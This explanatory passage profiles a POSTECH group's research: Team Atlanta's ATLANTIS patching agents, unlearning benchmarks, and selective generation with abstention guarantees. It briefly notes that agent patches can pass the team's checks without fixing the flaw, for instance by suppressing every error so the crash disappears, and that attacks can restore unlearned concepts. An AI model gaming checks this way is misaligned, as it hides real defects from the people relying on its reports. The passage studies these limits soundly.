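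A manager program reruns each such input to confirm the crash, removes duplicates and sends the rest for repair. Several patching agents, which use a language model to work through a task in many steps, then try to write a fix. ATLANTIS rebuilds the software with the patch, tries the crashing input again and runs the available tests. The most successful agent in the final produced 29 patches that passed these checks, and the agents together produced patches for 42 flaws.

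The organisers inspected the 42 patches by hand and gave credit for 31. They did not publish their reasons for rejecting the rest, about a quarter of the patches that had passed the team's own checks. A patch can pass such checks without removing the flaw, for example by catching every error so that the crash no longer shows. The checks put no proven limit on the share of bad patches.

### The POSTECH group's part

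In *DARPA AIxCC Winner!*, Park (2025) wrote that he led the POSTECH group, which included his students Minjae Gwon and Minjae Lee. He said the group worked on patch generation, mainly with custom models. Kim and colleagues list all three as authors but credit the system to the whole team. Team Atlanta's *Minjae Gwon*, a profile page, lists Gwon as a member of the patch team and links to an article on the custom model. The group therefore most likely contributed to that model, though it is unclear who did which part.

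The model addresses a limitation of language models, which can't read millions of lines of code at once. Their patches often fail because their input lacks a definition from elsewhere in the program. The team noticed this with a flaw in Nginx, a widely used web server. In 20 attempts without two needed definitions, an existing patching tool produced five patches that compiled. When given the definitions, it produced 18.

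Team Atlanta's *Teaching LLMs to Retrieve* describes how the team trained a small model, Meta's three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, to choose which definitions to retrieve. The small model chooses in four rounds, each building on what it has already retrieved, and then a larger general-purpose model writes the patch. During training, the small model made 12 parallel attempts at each flaw. It received one reward for correctly formatted requests and another based on whether the final patch compiled, kept the program working and removed the flaw. Training then made the choices from the better attempts more likely.

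The team trained it on only seven flaws. In a test on 18 flaws, three successive versions led to 9, 11 and 10 sound patches. The test did not include the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much the training helped. As the model learned to handle new flaws, it tended to get worse at earlier ones. In the contest final it contributed to a sound patch for Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, but the published results do not separate its patches from the rest.

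### Use outside the contest

All seven finalists released their code, but for more than half a year hardly anyone outside the teams could use it. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that the systems depended on a cloud environment that no longer existed after the contest. ATLANTIS alone needed more than 20 virtual machines. Each team had also built its own version of the same supporting software, and nobody could easily combine a good fuzzer from one system with a good patcher from another.

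OSS-CRS is a framework that runs such systems on an ordinary local machine, through a common interface and with a spending limit for each. Chin and colleagues moved ATLANTIS to it and ran the system on eight open-source projects, where it found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of high severity. The paper's authors, from Georgia Tech and Microsoft, include Taesoo Kim but not Park, Gwon or Lee.

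## What does his group at POSTECH work on now?

Since moving to Pohang, Park and his students have worked mostly on language models, and above all on when a model should answer "I don't know". They also study computer-generated code, image generators and drones.

### The lab and its funding

Park runs POSTECH's Machine Learning Lab with other faculty members. One of them, Dongwoo Kim, studies the geometric structure of datasets and models and how it affects learning algorithms. Park is also an adjunct member of the university's CompSec Lab, a computer security group led by Seulbae Kim.

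Minjae Lee, who took part in Team Atlanta, is co-first author of the group's two main papers on abstention. Jaewoo Jeong, who won a fellowship from the computer science department in 2025, works on generated code. Byeonggyu Kim, who began a master's degree under Park in 2024, works on the security of robots and drones, including attacks that feed a drone false GPS signals.

The group's funding comes largely from the South Korean government. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025; revised 2026) attributes 30% of its funding to the Global AI Frontier Lab, 20% to the National AI Research Lab project, and 20% to a grant called "Safety Shielding". The remaining 30% comes from three other government grants, the largest of which accounts for 20%.

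With Dongwoo Kim, Park has also studied unlearning in image generators. A company may want its model to stop drawing a certain celebrity, a copyrighted character or nudity, without training a new model. Earlier tests mostly checked whether the unwanted concept was gone and whether the pictures still looked good. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested methods on 33 concepts and also looked for side effects, such as the loss of related concepts that the model should have kept. They also checked whether the concept came back when a user asked in another language or attacked the model. No method did best on every criterion. The computer vision conference ICCV accepted the paper in 2025, and a newer benchmark, *eval-unlearn* (2026), cites it.

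### Why lists of answers suit free text badly

A dog app can go through every breed it covers and list those with a high enough score. A language model can answer a question in endlessly many ways, and many of them express the same fact in different words. The model's probability is spread over these wordings, so each may get a low score even when their combined probability is high. A list that meets its error limit can then be enormous, and the user still has to pick one answer from it.

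One remedy is to group answers by meaning. *TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) does this for systems that search for documents and then write an answer from them, the kind Park used as an example in his 2024 seminar. It builds a set of passages that should include the relevant one, has the model write 30 answers for each passage, and merges those that mean the same thing. It also looks for the split of the total error limit between search and writing that gives the smallest sets. In tests on four datasets, the final sets contained a right answer about as often as promised or more often. At the 80% and 90% levels, they were 16.2% smaller on average than without tuning the split.

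The sets were still long, with GPT-3.5's holding about ten different meanings at the 90% level for one collection of questions. When asked who starred with Judy Garland in *A Star Is Born*, the system listed the correct answer, James Mason, along with Lady Gaga and Judy Garland herself. Li and his co-authors, who include Park, also tested only questions for which the search could find the relevant passage and the model could produce a right answer within 30 tries, so the promised rate does not cover questions the system cannot answer.

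### One answer or none

Selective generation avoids lists. The model writes one answer, a score function rates it, and the system shows it only if the score reaches a threshold. Otherwise the user sees "I don't know". Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, show how to choose the threshold so that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set,

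P[ the answer is wrong | the system answers ] ≤ ε

NeurIPS chose this paper as a spotlight in 2024. Unlike the guarantee in the hospital alarm test, its guarantee limits the selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong.

Lee and his co-authors judge answers by textual entailment, which means that an answer is right if the reference answer follows from it. An exact comparison would reject some right answers, such as "Tom Felton" when the reference names Thomas Andrew Felton as the actor who plays Draco Malfoy. People judge entailment for each pair, and their judgements can be looser than the definition, so the guarantee limits errors as the annotators understood them. For example, when asked when the film about Benjamin Button came out, the small model Alpaca-7B answered 2008. The paper counts this as correct, although the reference answer, 25 December 2008, does not follow from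 it.

Judging thousands of pairs by hand is expensive, so the method also uses pairs that nobody has judged. An existing classifier scores how well each generated answer agrees with the reference. The hand-judged pairs are used to set a cut-off on this score, with the binomial procedure from Park's doctorate, so that the classifier rarely passes a wrong answer. It then judges the remaining pairs. Its mistakes do not break the guarantee, because of a simple identity:

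share wrong = share wrong but passed − share right but failed + share failed

Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and the classifier passes 3 of the wrong answers and fails 8 of the right ones. It then fails 25 answers in all, 17 wrong and 8 right, and the number of wrong answers is 25 + 3 − 8 = 20. The method estimates the share of failed answers from the unjudged pairs, which are plentiful, and the other two terms from the judged pairs, with a safety margin for each. If no threshold can meet the target, the algorithm reports the lowest limit it can guarantee.

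The experiments used Natural Questions, a large public collection of factual questions, with ε at 25% and δ at 2%. GPT-3.5 answered 73% of the questions, and 16% of its answers were wrong. Alpaca-7B answered 32%, with 7% wrong. A version that used only human judgements answered 75% with GPT-3.5 and 30% with Alpaca-7B, but it needed a third more judgements, so the unjudged pairs mainly saved labour. One shortcut without a guarantee answered 82% with GPT-3.5 and still stayed under the error limit, but it answered only 17% with a poorer score function. Both models are long out of date, and a limit of one wrong answer in four is generous.

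### Running code instead of judging it

People find it hard to tell by reading whether two programs do the same thing, but a computer can run them. Jeong, Kim and Park (2026), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, replace the human judgement of entailment with automatic tests. The Kim here is Taesoo Kim, and ICML published the paper in 2026. They generate the tests by fuzzing, the technique behind much of ATLANTIS. Each test is an input with its expected output, and a program ŷ counts as correct if

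P[ ŷ(u) = v ] ≥ 1 − α

where u is a random test input, v is the expected output and α is the share of failures that the user tolerates. Nobody can run every possible test, so the method again uses a binomial bound. If a program passes 100 random tests out of 100, for instance, one can be 95% confident that it would pass at least 97% of all such tests. The system learns from these results when to show a program and when to abstain.

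Jeong and colleagues tested this with four code models and four programming languages, and report that it controlled the share of wrong programs while still answering reasonably often. They mention security patches as one use of generated code, and Team Atlanta's patch checks had no such proven limit. But tolerating programs that fail on rare inputs is awkward in security, because attackers look for those inputs.

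### Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

All these methods need a calibration set, and their guarantees no longer hold when users start asking about other things. Once a chatbot is in use, though, users can rate the answer they see with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Lee, Jung and Park set the threshold from these ratings alone, without assuming anything about where the questions come from. An opponent who has seen all the system's earlier decisions may even choose the questions, as long as he cannot predict the current threshold. The system therefore draws the threshold at random.

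They treat the choice of threshold as a bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits": a gambler picks one machine per round and sees only what that machine pays. Here the machines are 1,000 thresholds, evenly spaced from 0 to 1. Each round has a cost, which depends on the target α for the selective risk and on the number of rounds T. A right answer costs nothing, and the other costs are

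abstaining: (1 + λα) / (1 + λ)

a wrong answer: λ / (1 + λ)

In the experiments, λ is √T, where T is the number of rounds. With 30,000 rounds and a target of 0.1, abstaining carries a loss of 0.105 and a wrong answer a loss of 0.994, so answering has the lower expected loss when the chance of error is below about 10.6%. A smaller λ would increase the loss for abstaining relative to that for a wrong answer, so the system would answer more often.

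Regret is the system's total cost minus the total cost of the single threshold that would have done best over all the rounds. Bandit algorithms come with proven limits on regret, and the paper's main lemma turns these into limits on wrong answers. The link is the highest threshold, 1, which no score can reach. A system that always used it would never answer and never be wrong. Low regret means that the real system cannot do much worse than this silent one, and that caps its mistakes. If A is the number of answers given and W the number of wrong ones, then

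W − αA ≤ A/√T + (1 + 1/√T) × regret

The left side is the number of wrong answers beyond what the target allows.

An ordinary bandit algorithm learns about one threshold per round, which is slow with 1,000 of them. But one rating gives the penalty for many thresholds. Suppose the system draws a threshold of 0.5, the answer scores 0.7, and the user presses thumbs down. Every threshold up to 0.7 would have let the same wrong answer through, so the algorithm adds the penalty to all of them. If it had drawn 0.8, it would have abstained and added the penalty for abstaining to every threshold above 0.7. It divides each penalty by roughly the probability of drawing a threshold from the group that received it, which makes up for groups it seldom tries. Thresholds with high total penalties then become less likely to be drawn in later rounds.

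Lee, Jung and Park call this "feedback unlocking". With H thresholds, their limit on regret grows with √(T ln H). The ordinary algorithm's limit grows with √(TH ln H), which is about 32 times as large when H is 1,000. Apart from a constant factor, the limit with feedback unlocking is as good as if the system learned the right answer after every question.

### How much the guarantee allows

Putting the pieces together gives a limit on excess errors per question. With probability at least 1 − δ,

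(W − αA)/T ≤ A/(T√T) + (1 + 1/√T) × [ 4√(ln H / T) + (1/T + 1/√(T ln H)) × ln(2/δ) ]

For 30,000 rounds, 1,000 thresholds and δ = 0.05, the term 4√(ln H / T) is 0.061, and the whole right side is about 0.075 if the system answers every question.

One experiment used 30,000 rounds, 1,000 thresholds and a target of 5%. With these values, the theorem allows a selective risk of up to 12.5%, two and a half times the target. If the system answers only half the questions, the same excess is spread over half as many answers, and the limit rises to about 19%. The excess is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so reducing it to one percentage point would take about 1.7 million rounds. For the ordinary bandit algorithm, the limit at 30,000 rounds is above 100%, so it gives no guarantee.

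On Natural Questions, GPT-5.4 was wrong 28.2% of the time when it answered every question. With a target error rate of 20%, the new method reduced this to 18.1% over 30,000 rounds. But if the model answered 80% of the questions, the theorem would guarantee only that the error rate stayed below about 29%, which is no better than never abstaining, so the evidence that the method works at this scale comes from the experiments.

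### The tests with GPT-5.4

The most lifelike test simulated 15,000 turns of conversation. One model asked questions about a passage of text, switching to a new passage at least every ten turns, GPT-5.4 answered, and another model rated the answers. Selective risk fell steadily to about 0.11, just above the target of 0.10, compared with about 0.19 when GPT-5.4 answered everything. In another test, a model played an opponent who tried to get wrong answers past the system. The opponent first asked only hard questions, which made the system abstain more, and then mixed in easy ones on which the system's scores were too low. Selective risk stayed under that test's looser target of 0.20.

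The method did worse when most questions were hard. The table gives the selective risk for steady streams of 60,000 questions, again with a target of 0.10. The questions came from Natural Questions and from TriviaQA, which is easier for these models.

| Share from Natural Questions | GPT-5.4 | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.070 | 0.082 |
| 40% | 0.087 | 0.093 |
| 60% | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| 80% | 0.138 | 0.130 |

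The error rate for each dataset hardly changed with the mix, staying between 16% and 21% on Natural Questions and between 5% and 7% on TriviaQA. The guarantee covers the stream as a whole, so many good answers to easy questions can offset bad answers to hard ones. Someone who asks only hard questions may get wrong answers about twice as often as the target rate, even when the overall rate meets the target. The result of 0.138 also misses the target for the whole stream, though by no more than the theorem allows for 60,000 rounds.

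The score is probably part of the problem. To compute it, the system has GPT-5.4 answer each question five more times and measures how well the answers agree. On Natural Questions, 44.5% of the answers got the highest possible score, and 14.8% of those were wrong. No threshold can separate answers with equal scores, so for a target below 14.8% the system moves towards never answering. The few answers it gives along the way can have a selective risk well above the target. Lee, Jung and Park acknowledge that a poor score leads to more abstention and slower progress, and suggest using more information about each question.

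Another weakness is that the ratings in the tests on the two datasets came from a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, rather than from people. It compared each answer with the reference, and it agreed with human judgements 91.69% of the time on about 4,300 answers. Lee, Jung and Park also flipped some ratings at random to see how much such errors matter. With up to 10% flipped, selective risk exceeded a target of 0.20 by at most 0.008, and with 20% flipped, by at most 0.029. However, they measured this risk against the small model's original ratings. Random flips are also easier to handle than a consistent bias, and a rating model from the same family as GPT-5.4 may well accept the same falsehoods. The method also assumes a rating after every answer, but most users of a real chatbot never rate any.
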